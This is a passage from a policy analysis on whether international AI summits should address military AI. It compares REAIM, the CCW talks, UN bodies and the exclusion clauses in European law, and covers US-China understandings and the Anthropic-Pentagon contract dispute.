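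South Korea's foreign and defence ministries ran the REAIM summit, held in Seoul four months after the AI summit there. The foreign minister chaired the ministerial roundtable and the defence minister gave a keynote. The opening session also included the heads of the Dutch, Singaporean, Kenyan and British delegations, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024). Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) puts attendance at 1,952 people from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level. Korean companies demonstrated military uses of AI in the hotel lobby, partly to promote their products to visitors.

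Which ministers attend affects what each meeting can achieve. A digital minister can ask a company how it tests a new model but cannot order an army to test a targeting system. A defence minister can give that order but influences the company that built the underlying model mainly as a customer.

The companies are less neatly divided. The Bletchley summit did not cover defence, but the guest list published by the UK government includes two companies that supply armed forces: Helsing, a German company that develops AI for weapons, and Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System that US forces later used in Iran. At The Hague earlier that year, REAIM's endorsers had called on the private sector to share its good practices for responsible AI, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Companies with both civilian and military customers could take such practices from one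 set of meetings to the other, though neither requires them to.

### Civil society and smaller states

Universities, think tanks and campaign groups had 46 places on the Bletchley guest list, slightly more than industry. Many of these organisations specialised in AI research or safety. More than 100 groups, including trade unions, signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity" because it left out workers and others whom AI directly affects, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. Organisations could sign the main statement in Paris, and those that signed included a European consumer association and the AI company Hugging Face.

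The New Delhi summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, are sceptical about what this wider access achieved. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who pointed out on a panel that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the technology executives attended. Her panel was in a distant room, in the last session of the last day. The summit also coincided with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

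REAIM was more open at first. At The Hague, the endorsers invited companies, universities and civil society to contribute to international discussions. But attending or supporting a text gives a campaign group no power over its wording, which governments still largely control at both sets of summits.

Smaller states also had better access to REAIM in 2023. Two months before Bletchley, UKTN (2023) reported that the UK had invited only six of the EU's 27 members: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. These six were also the only EU countries to join the Bletchley Declaration individually. Luxembourg, Malta, Mongolia and Yemen endorsed the Hague text but were absent from Bletchley.

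Few of Africa's 54 countries appear in either set. Three joined the Bletchley Declaration and seven signed in Paris. Four endorsed the REAIM text in The Hague, and four endorsed the one in A Coruña. Horowitz and Kahn argue that REAIM could serve such countries better by helping them build expertise in military AI, and that the middle-sized powers running it should not worry too much about whether the United States and China take part. That would make REAIM more useful to governments still working out their policies, but it would do little to address how the two strongest military powers behave.

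### Invitation and membership

The host of a summit decides whom to invite and on what terms, which makes agreement easier. Britain held the Bletchley summit without Russia and admitted China to only some of the meetings, so neither government could stop the smaller group's work on testing models. But a government left out of a meeting has little reason to respect what the others agree there.

In the UN General Assembly, all 193 member states have a seat and an equal vote, and no host can exclude them. The CCW is open to any state that joins the treaty.

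The two systems also differ in how openly a government has to refuse. A state that opposes a UN resolution can vote against it or abstain, and its choice is recorded. At a summit, it can leave its name off the list of signatories without explaining why. A missing name might mean that the government objected to the text, was waiting for approval from its capital or did not attend.

A right to attend is also of little use to people who cannot afford the journey. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers of the 2027 AI summit to support participants who face visa problems or lack the money to stay in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. Delegations to the CCW talks in Geneva pay the same prices.

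## What a military exclusion leaves out

A military exclusion is a clause or practice that keeps military uses outside the scope of a law, body or meeting. It can be based on the user, which excludes everything the armed forces do, or on the purpose, which excludes anything done for military or national security reasons, even by civilians. It can also be based on the subject of debate, usually weapons, in which case delegates can still discuss an army's hospitals or payroll.

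The same system can be inside under one test and outside under another.

| System | User: armed forces | Purpose: military or national security | Subject: weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers use AI to find survivors after a flood | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| A civilian spy agency uses AI to search phone records | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| A private contractor uses AI to choose bombing targets for an army | Inside | Outside | Outside |
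| A navy uses a gun that finds and shoots down missiles by itself | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Only the gun is classified the same way under every definition of "military". Diplomats thinking mainly of such weapons can agree to exclude "the military" without noticing that they have to choose a definition.

### The two European laws

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, exempts military AI according to its purpose. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" involved, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Act therefore does not cover a private contractor working for an army, but it does cover an army when it uses AI for something non-military.

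The word "exclusively" is harder to interpret. Suppose a company sells software that counts cattle in drone footage, and an army buys a copy to count tanks. The software as a whole does not serve an exclusively military purpose. But Recital 24, an explanatory passage that DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces on its website, places the army's use outside the Act even if the army doesn't modify the software. The company still has to comply with the Act for the copies it sells to farmers. A separate version made only for armies would fall entirely outside the Act.

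EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, misses this point when it describes the exclusion as applying to systems "designed exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The army's use of the cattle counter is outside the Act even though nobody designed the counter for war.

National security is harder to delimit than defence. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. Police who scan a crowd outside a stadium for wanted men are probably protecting public security. An intelligence service could use identical software to scan the same crowd for foreign agents and say it is protecting national security.

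The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put two exclusions in its convention on AI. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The state may still choose to apply it, and those activities must respect international law, including human rights law. Article 3(4) places "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention, repeating a clause in the organisation's 1949 founding statute.

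Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever type of body carries out the activity. "Blanket" is a little strong for that clause, which has a human rights condition, and better suits the defence clause, which has none. The convention adds nothing to the duties an army already has under other treaties and international humanitarian law.

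### The "non-military domain" at the UN

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. The panel summarises research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and presents its annual report at the dialogue. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both bodies to "the non-military domain" and excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes" from their activities.

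Negotiators widened this limit in stages. In an early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to set up the two bodies. In the next United Nations draft, the phrase described the resolution itself, which would "not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The panel's scientists could still have argued that this left them free to summarise research on military AI. The United Nations draft of 17 July ruled out that reading by extending the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and states kept this wording in the final text.

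The clause is in the preamble, where states usually put background rather than decisions, but it is too explicit for the panel to ignore. It would also have complicated the Global Commission on REAIM's plan for an expert network that worked with both bodies.

The resolution does not define "military purposes". One of the dialogue's topics is "robust human oversight" of AI systems in a manner that complies with international law. Delegates can discuss a doctor's oversight of a diagnostic system under this heading, but not an officer's oversight of a targeting system. They could discuss problems common to both, such as people's tendency to trust a machine too much, as long as they do not refer to military uses.

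Eight months earlier, in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), states had affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. China had favoured addressing civilian and military AI separately. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that two earlier Assembly resolutions, one American and one Chinese, dealt only with civilian AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also wanted states to address military AI, and supported a possible separate resolution on it.

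States can reconsider the terms of the panel and the dialogue at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

#### The Second Committee's vote

States adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote. In November 2026, however, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, was divided over a Russian draft supporting the panel and the dialogue. In the draft, states would recognise the UN as a place for governments to discuss how AI can help development, leaving military uses aside. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft will become a resolution only if the full Assembly approves it.

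The draft received 57 votes against, but none of the objections that EconoTimes reports concerned its limit to non-military AI. Governments that disagreed about much else in the draft seem to have taken that limit for granted. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN review of digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money to help poorer countries take part in the next dialogue.

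### Exclusion by agenda

The AI summits exclude military AI mostly by leaving it off the agenda. The footnote limiting the Paris statement to civil applications is the closest they have come to a clause like those above.

A forum can take up military topics more easily when only its agenda has left them out than when a written rule excludes them. India could invite a general to speak in New Delhi without amending anything, but the chairs of the UN dialogue would have to explain how such a speech complied with the General Assembly resolution that limits the dialogue to non-military AI. The Lords committee could ask ministers to apply the Bletchley principles to defence because nothing in the declaration prevented it. A parliamentary committee that made the same request about the Council of Europe's convention would have to contend with Article 3(4), which excludes national defence.

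A summit agenda does not define what it leaves out, so nobody can be sure where the limit lies. A court applying the AI Act would eventually have to decide what "exclusively" means, but at a summit the host decides who speaks, and other governments learn where the limit was only when they see the programme.

### Four hard cases

The table applies these limits, and those of the military forums, to four cases, assuming that each arises where the European laws apply.

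| Case | AI Act | Council of Europe convention | UN panel and dialogue | AI summits | REAIM | CCW talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army plans operations with a commercial model | Civilian version only | No | No | The model's general safety only | Yes | No |
| A safety institute tests a model's skill at cyber attacks | Depends on the purpose | Optional at most | Yes, as civilian research | Yes | Only if armed forces use the results | No |
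| Software proposes targets and a person approves every strike | No | No | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A supplier and a defence ministry dispute limits on use | No | No | No | No | The uses, but not the dispute | Autonomous weapons, but not the dispute |

#### A commercial model for planning

Military use of commercial AI models is already routine. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. A staff officer might ask such a model to plan a brigade's river crossing.

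The company's promises at the Seoul AI summit would apply to the model but not to the plan for the river crossing, because they concern severe risks and the companies did not have a bad crossing in mind. The REAIM texts cover the officer's use of the model, including whether the army has tested it for this purpose and trained its staff to question its answers.

Whether the AI Act covers a model used by an army would depend largely on whether the army buys the ordinary product. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites US officials who describe early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. A tuned version sold in Europe only to armed forces would be outside the Act, even though it might share nearly all its code with a chatbot that the Act covers.

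#### A test of cyber-attack skill

A government safety institute might test whether a new model can break into a simulated power station. An exclusion based on who runs the test would not apply, because the institute is civilian, but one based on purpose could, because the test may serve national security. The AI Act's exclusion would apply only if that were the test's sole purpose. A company that ran the same test before putting the model on general sale would also have a commercial purpose.

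The Council of Europe's convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A sealed simulation would probably qualify for this exemption, but a test that might spread to a real hospital's network would not.

Cyberattacks are the case that the AI summits cover best, since governments and companies at Bletchley agreed on testing models for national security risks. Their concern was that attackers might misuse the models. An army could use the same test results to decide which model to buy for its own attacks. That use would fall under REAIM, whose 2024 text calls for particular attention to cyber operations.

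#### A targeting aid with human approval

When software ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike, a person decides on the target and the timing. The GGE's September 2026 description therefore probably does not cover the system, which leaves it outside the CCW talks.

The September text includes a measure against automation bias, but only for weapons that attack without an operator's intervention. It does not apply to the targeting aid, where the only safeguard is an officer who might approve forty recommendations in an hour without studying any of them. One could argue that such an officer is not really deciding, so the aid should count as attacking without an operator's intervention, but the text sets no standard for how carefully a person must decide.

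REAIM does cover the system, and so did the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026. At that meeting, Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) called for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until states agree on rules and safeguards. The campaign group also urged states not to use "defence" or "national security" as a blanket justification for avoiding regulation. Its proposals would bring targeting aids under independent oversight, which none of the existing texts requires.

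If a coastguard used the same software to find smugglers' boats, the AI Act would probably apply, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a court opinion, reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. It dates Anthropic's refusal to 26 February.

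On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that the US government had historically reserved such labels for Chinese- or Russian-owned companies. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon to fill the gap. Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that US forces depend on.

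Two courts have reached different results on parallel designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she considered the designation unlawful retaliation and did not think Anthropic's products were a meaningful threat to national security. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

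On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department believed the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as covering sabotage and similar manipulation, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

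Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers.

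None of the international forums could have settled this dispute. The CCW talks cover autonomous weapons, but only states can be parties to the treaty, and a company cannot bring a complaint there. REAIM covers those weapons and much military intelligence work, but its texts are voluntary and do not address whether a supplier may restrict its customer. The AI summits have obtained promises from AI companies about severe risks, but no promise from governments to respect the limits those companies set.

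Chatham House concludes that governments and companies are making the most consequential decisions about uses of AI when they negotiate contracts. It attributes this to international frameworks on AI being voluntary. That explanation is incomplete, because the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention are binding but would not have helped here, since they exclude defence and allow broad exceptions for national security.

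Constantin argues that the dispute could not have happened the same way in Europe, where a company that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on and no regulator to appeal to. That is true of the AI Act, but Anthropic did not rely on an AI law either. It won in California on constitutional grounds and lost in Washington under a procurement law. A European company could presumably also rely on general law if a government punished it for its terms.

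The Pentagon's phrase "any lawful use" also makes international law matter more. If the United States had joined a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, a contract with that phrase would not have authorised their use. A REAIM text or a summit declaration does not make any use unlawful, so it does not change what such a contract permits.

Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance of Americans, is even further outside the scope of the military forums, which deal mainly with armed conflict. The Council of Europe's convention comes closer to covering it. Its preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", but a government could decline to apply the convention to surveillance it classes as a national security matter.

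## The case for keeping defence out of the AI summits

Supporters of separate meetings have five main arguments. Rival powers may cooperate on AI safety only while nobody is discussing their armed forces. The ministries and companies at the AI summits know little about the law and practice of war. A two-day meeting has no time for another large subject. Another forum on military AI could weaken the existing ones. The strongest military powers may settle questions about military AI between themselves anyway. Few people hold all five views. Governments have seldom explained why they left defence out, so some of the reasoning has to be inferred from what officials did or said in passing.

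### Participation by rivals

RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of expert views published by the London defence think tank before the Bletchley summit, argued that an agreement on AI safety is worth much less if a leading AI power stays out of it. The organisers feared that an advanced model might help someone find information for a biological attack. If China had no part in agreeing the safeguards, people could still misuse Chinese models. Like-minded countries already had the G7 and other forums for working without China.

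The next step in the argument is that China would come only if military AI stayed off the agenda. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, predicted this in UKTN in August 2023, citing tension between China and the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy. The second reason has nothing to do with China and could have influenced a British government even at a meeting of allies. Jones thought that without China there would probably be some discussion of military AI, but no conclusion.

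Discussing military AI at the summits could discourage countries from sharing safety findings. Suppose British testers discover a way to remove the safeguards from a Chinese model. China's technology officials would want to know, so that the developer could fix it. But if the next session were about how the Chinese army uses the same model, the defence ministry would want to approve whatever the delegation said. It might also treat the British finding as a clue to what Britain knows about the ministry's own systems, and the technology officials would probably say less as a result.

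The record only partly supports this argument. The United States and China both attended the Bletchley summit, which did not have defence on its agenda, but nine months earlier both had endorsed the REAIM text in The Hague, which was entirely about military AI. The two governments have both endorsed two of the four AI summit texts and one of the three REAIM texts, a small difference based on only seven texts.

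Chinese officials have also been willing to discuss military AI in person. *From Principles to Action* (2024), a commentary from Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, called REAIM one of the few places where Chinese and American officials meet to discuss the subject. A participant in that year's REAIM summit said on a podcast from Just Security, an American law and policy publication, that Chinese representatives had privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, including systems that help choose targets.

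At Paris, France restricted the main statement to civilian AI and still lost the support of the United States and Britain. China refused to endorse the text of the AI summit in Seoul, and Brookings suggested that China may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as promoting a Western view of AI governance. These refusals do not contradict the argument, which is only that leaving out defence is necessary for the support of rival powers. But they make the exclusion less valuable, since a host can give up an important subject and still lose a major power over something else.

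The New Delhi summit is a more direct test, because an Indian general gave a keynote on military decisions and the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. But the speech did not commit those governments to anything, and they might have reacted differently to a paragraph on targeting in the declaration.

Leaving out defence also led to less sharing of safety findings than supporters of separation promise. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said of some sessions at Bletchley that "it might not be appropriate for China to join", according to MR Online, a left-wing website. China did not join the governments that agreed a plan there for testing models, or those that agreed in Seoul to build a network of safety institutes. Supporters of separation can point to the Chinese developer Zhipu, which signed the companies' safety commitments in Seoul. Brookings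 thought Beijing had probably approved this as a "trial balloon", to see what would happen if it let its leading AI companies join. It is not known whether Beijing would have approved it if defence had also been on the agenda.

Michael Frank of CSIS thought a quarrel between rivals at Bletchley would have been out of place, but he expected the friendly mood to end soon. He wrote that the countries' interests "diverge dramatically" on AI and cyber attacks. The participation argument is therefore a good reason to keep military commitments out of a summit's main declaration, at least while the host is trying to get both Washington and Beijing to sign, but a much weaker reason to keep the subject off the programme.

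### Expertise

British defence ministers came closest to making the argument about expertise. The Earl of Minto told the House of Lords that the GGE was the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons, and Cartlidge thought humanitarian law was already the best way to regulate them. Digital ministries and most AI companies do not apply that law.

Suppose a targeting system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one five times in a hundred. A safety institute could measure that rate, but it could not decide from the rate alone whether an army may use the system, because humanitarian law sets no general limit on errors. A commander has to consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether there are practical ways to reduce that harm. An attack with the system might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful on a road full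 of refugees. The commander's judgement may also depend on secret information, such as what the army expects to gain from the attack.

Horowitz and Kahn worry that even the specialised talks are losing touch with military practice. They write that diplomats tend to emphasise risks and limits, while armed forces want to work out how to use AI safely and effectively. If the gap grows, governments could write policies that do not fit the systems they are meant to govern, and armed forces would keep deploying AI under a patchwork of rules, without learning from each other's experience. Horowitz and Kahn mainly criticise the UN talks, but a meeting of digital ministers would probably be even further from military practice.

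One objection is that governments can choose whom they send and invite, as India did with its general and France with its Military Talks. Secrecy also need not prevent agreement. REAIM summits are open enough for companies to demonstrate their products in a hotel lobby, yet states have agreed there on how armies should test systems and train operators. They did not have to reveal how any particular weapon works.

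Defence ministries lack some expertise too. When a staff officer uses a commercial model to plan an operation, the people who know most about why it invents facts work for its developer or for a safety institute. Supporters of separation can point out that REAIM's hosts could invite these experts, which would be much easier than adding defence to an AI summit. But each host would decide whether to invite them, because states did not take up the Global Commission's proposal for a permanent network of experts.

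### Time and focus

The British government defended the narrow scope of its summit by pointing to the other international talks on AI. According to CSIS, those talks either focused on other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. Nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Indonesia, belonged to none of the three main groups (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). These countries have very different military interests, and a narrow subject made it easier for them to agree on something.

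Brookings also wanted the summits to stay focused on safety, but later hosts have widened the agenda to subjects such as the arts, so they cannot easily claim that there is no time to discuss weapons. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, called military uses "the elephant in the room" after the AI summit in Seoul. It argued that any discussion of AI safety must include plans for regulating them, and cited Lavender, an Israeli AI program used in the Gaza war.

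A defender of separation can reasonably reply that a crowded agenda is a reason to stop adding subjects. But this is an argument about priorities that would apply equally to culture, and it is not a reason to leave out defence in particular.

Governments do most of the drafting before a summit, which is why the programme for the 2026 REAIM summit needed only half an hour for the final statement. The two-day length of an AI summit is therefore a smaller problem than the risk that officials would spend the last weeks of drafting on one paragraph about weapons. Delegates to the CCW spent years on how to describe an autonomous weapon. An AI summit declaration does not need everyone's consent, so a government that disliked the paragraph could refuse to sign, but a host who wanted many signatories would be tempted to make the paragraph meaningless.

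France avoided this problem by covering weapons in a separate declaration, so governments could sign the main statement without signing the one on weapons. The drawback was that most of the governments at the summit made no commitment on military AI.

GK Strategy, a British consultancy, said in the week of the Bletchley summit that early thinking about the purpose of nuclear technology had been largely military, whereas experts expected AI to affect every part of life, so the summit would cover a wide range of subjects. This contrast is a good reason to have a forum for civilian AI, but it does not follow that the forum should exclude armies, since AI is expected to affect them too.

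The nuclear precedent is little help to supporters of separation. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear power, but its inspectors also check that states do not divert material from civilian programmes to weapons. The agency therefore deals with the link between civilian and military uses without negotiating disarmament. AI summits could not easily do the same, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, while an army can copy a civilian model without removing anything from the company that made it.

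### Duplication

When several forums deal with the same subject, a government can choose the least demanding one, a practice diplomats call forum shopping. A state that opposes any binding limit on autonomous weapons could endorse a sentence at an AI summit supporting human oversight of military AI, then argue at the CCW in Geneva that governments have already dealt with the problem and that a treaty is unnecessary.

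Russia makes the strongest form of this argument. It told the other CCW parties that discussing autonomous weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW, so it has an interest in keeping the subject there. The argument may still be right, but other governments have good reason to look for independent evidence.

REAIM provides some evidence on whether overlapping forums delay the CCW, because the two cover some of the same subjects. If they did, the CCW's work should have slowed after REAIM began in February 2023. Instead, the parties agreed that year to draft elements of an instrument, and the GGE adopted them in September 2026. Several of those elements resemble provisions in the REAIM texts and the US Political Declaration. This does not prove that the other forums helped, but they evidently did not prevent the CCW's most substantial progress in a decade.

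The deadlock that followed in November 2026 also arose inside the CCW, where Russia and the United States resisted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. No AI summit had adopted a text on weapons in the previous three years, so keeping defence out of the summits had not prevented delay in the CCW.

Governments already choose between forums. In 2026 the United States was more active in the CCW, where it has a veto, than in REAIM or the UN exchanges on military AI. Adding defence to the AI summits would give such a government only slightly more choice, because it has several forums to choose from now.

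A better version of the argument is that small countries may not have enough specialists to cover military AI at another meeting. In 2027 the GGE meets in March, REAIM in April, the AI summit in June and the GGE again from the end of August. A small country may have two or three diplomats who understand military AI. If the June summit took up the subject, they would have to prepare for it as well or leave it to colleagues from the digital ministry. Large countries would not have this problem, so they could have more influence over the result.

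### Talks between the United States and China

The Trump administration comes closest to acting on the view that the major powers should settle military questions between themselves. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on a principle for military AI.

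That was the latest of several exchanges between the two countries. They differ a great deal in how much either government put in writing.

| Meeting | Reported understanding on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement, but no signed agreement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents | White House fact sheet |
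| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken account |

#### From Lima to Washington

In Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) also mentioned the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months in which China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms. The United States had adopted a similar rule a month earlier, when a Biden administration national security memo prohibited using AI to bypass nuclear launch procedures.

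Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither the United States nor China had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes him as calling human control "a good place to start". Both governments gave up very little by making the promise, which is probably why they could agree, but it still gave later negotiators a written sentence to build on.

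Progress after that was slow. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Wang wrote in *Could military AI use be on the agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet* (2026) that the two sides might struggle to reach a consensus on military AI. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that the meeting had also helped make the approach to AI more pragmatic.

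Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more concrete results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, using Trump's preferred name for the technology. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

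These arrangements could easily overlap. If AI in an American early-warning system wrongly reported a Chinese missile launch, that would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. The officials involved would have a few minutes to decide which line to use.

#### Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from him:

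- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These commitments are different. The first, read literally, would apply to a Phalanx gun each time it automatically fired at a missile. The last would let a general order an offensive and leave every strike within it to machines. None of the three specifies what a person has to do to be "involved", so an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it might qualify.

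The Chinese government's account is vaguer and does not mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Neither that report nor Bessent's quoted remarks mention a written agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

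Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, and an oral understanding between two presidents can influence what their armies do. But if nobody wrote it down, a later president could deny it existed, and the two governments could sincerely disagree about what they had promised. The Lima understanding was narrower, but the White House issued a written statement about it.

The CCW review conference in Geneva was also an obvious place to write down the new understanding. American and Chinese diplomats were there that same week, and even one agreed sentence on human involvement would have been useful to them. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

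#### What two countries can settle

Two governments talking alone can set up a hotline without asking anyone else, and neither has to defend its position in front of a hundred other delegations. But the United States and China cannot settle how Israel, Russia or Ukraine uses AI in a war, and smaller countries may dislike the attempt. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, warned that other countries might come to see the new relationship as a bargain made without consulting them.

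These talks don't support keeping civilian and military AI apart either. At their Washington summit, the two presidents reached agreement on both AI incidents and military crisis communications. The participation argument is mainly about these two rival governments. However, they reached these agreements in private talks, with no joint declaration for ninety other governments to sign.

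## The case for bringing defence into the AI summits

As the Paris summit opened in February 2025, Taysir Mathlouthi, who works on EU policy for the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, complained that the summit's agenda left out the use of AI in war. In Middle East Eye's *AI-fuelled warfare is the terrifying reality* (2025), she called for dedicated spaces to discuss the subject at future AI summits, and for rules requiring companies to disclose their military partnerships. Baroness Hodgson had made a milder request in the House of Lords in 2024.

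Mathlouthi did not mention the French defence ministry's Military Talks, but the ministry had intended those for the defence AI community, and she was also complaining about access. She wrote that several organisations, including her own, had heard nothing about how to take part, and that the organisers had not answered emails asking for an invitation or visa help.

### One model, two kinds of customer

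Some of the companies that attend AI summits also supply armies. Mathlouthi cited press reports that Israeli intelligence units had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, extensively for surveillance. The Israeli military had also reportedly used Google's Vertex AI during the Gaza offensive to search large datasets for patterns that might indicate a threat. Both are general commercial services that a supermarket could use to forecast sales. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a UN News report, describes powerful AI chips designed for civilian use moving to the battlefield.

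Khotcholava pointed out in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026), an article for UNIDIR, that companies make design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told reporters that these choices determine whether a military system is reliable and predictable, according to ABC News. Suppose a company trains a model to answer even when it is unsure, because customers dislike "I don't know". The model might then direct a tourist to a restaurant that closed last year, or lead a staff officer to send a convoy to a bridge that no longer exists. The army can teach its officers to check the model's answers, but only the company can easily change how the model is trained.

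Supporters of separate meetings can accept these points and still argue for keeping defence off the agenda. If a company fixes a fault in a model for tourists, an officer who uses the same model benefits too. The safety promises companies made at the Seoul AI summit also apply to a model whoever buys it.

This reply is weaker when armies buy a version tuned for military use. An army might ask its supplier to remove a safeguard that stops the model explaining how to destroy a bridge, since that safeguard is sensible in a public chatbot but would hinder military engineers. The company's tests of the public version would then be a poor guide to how the army's version behaves.

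An AI summit could deal with this without discussing targeting. Governments could ask each company whether its published safety framework covers the model versions it builds for armed forces. Companies might object that their military contracts are secret, but a yes-or-no answer would reveal very little.

### Errors in targeting and escalation

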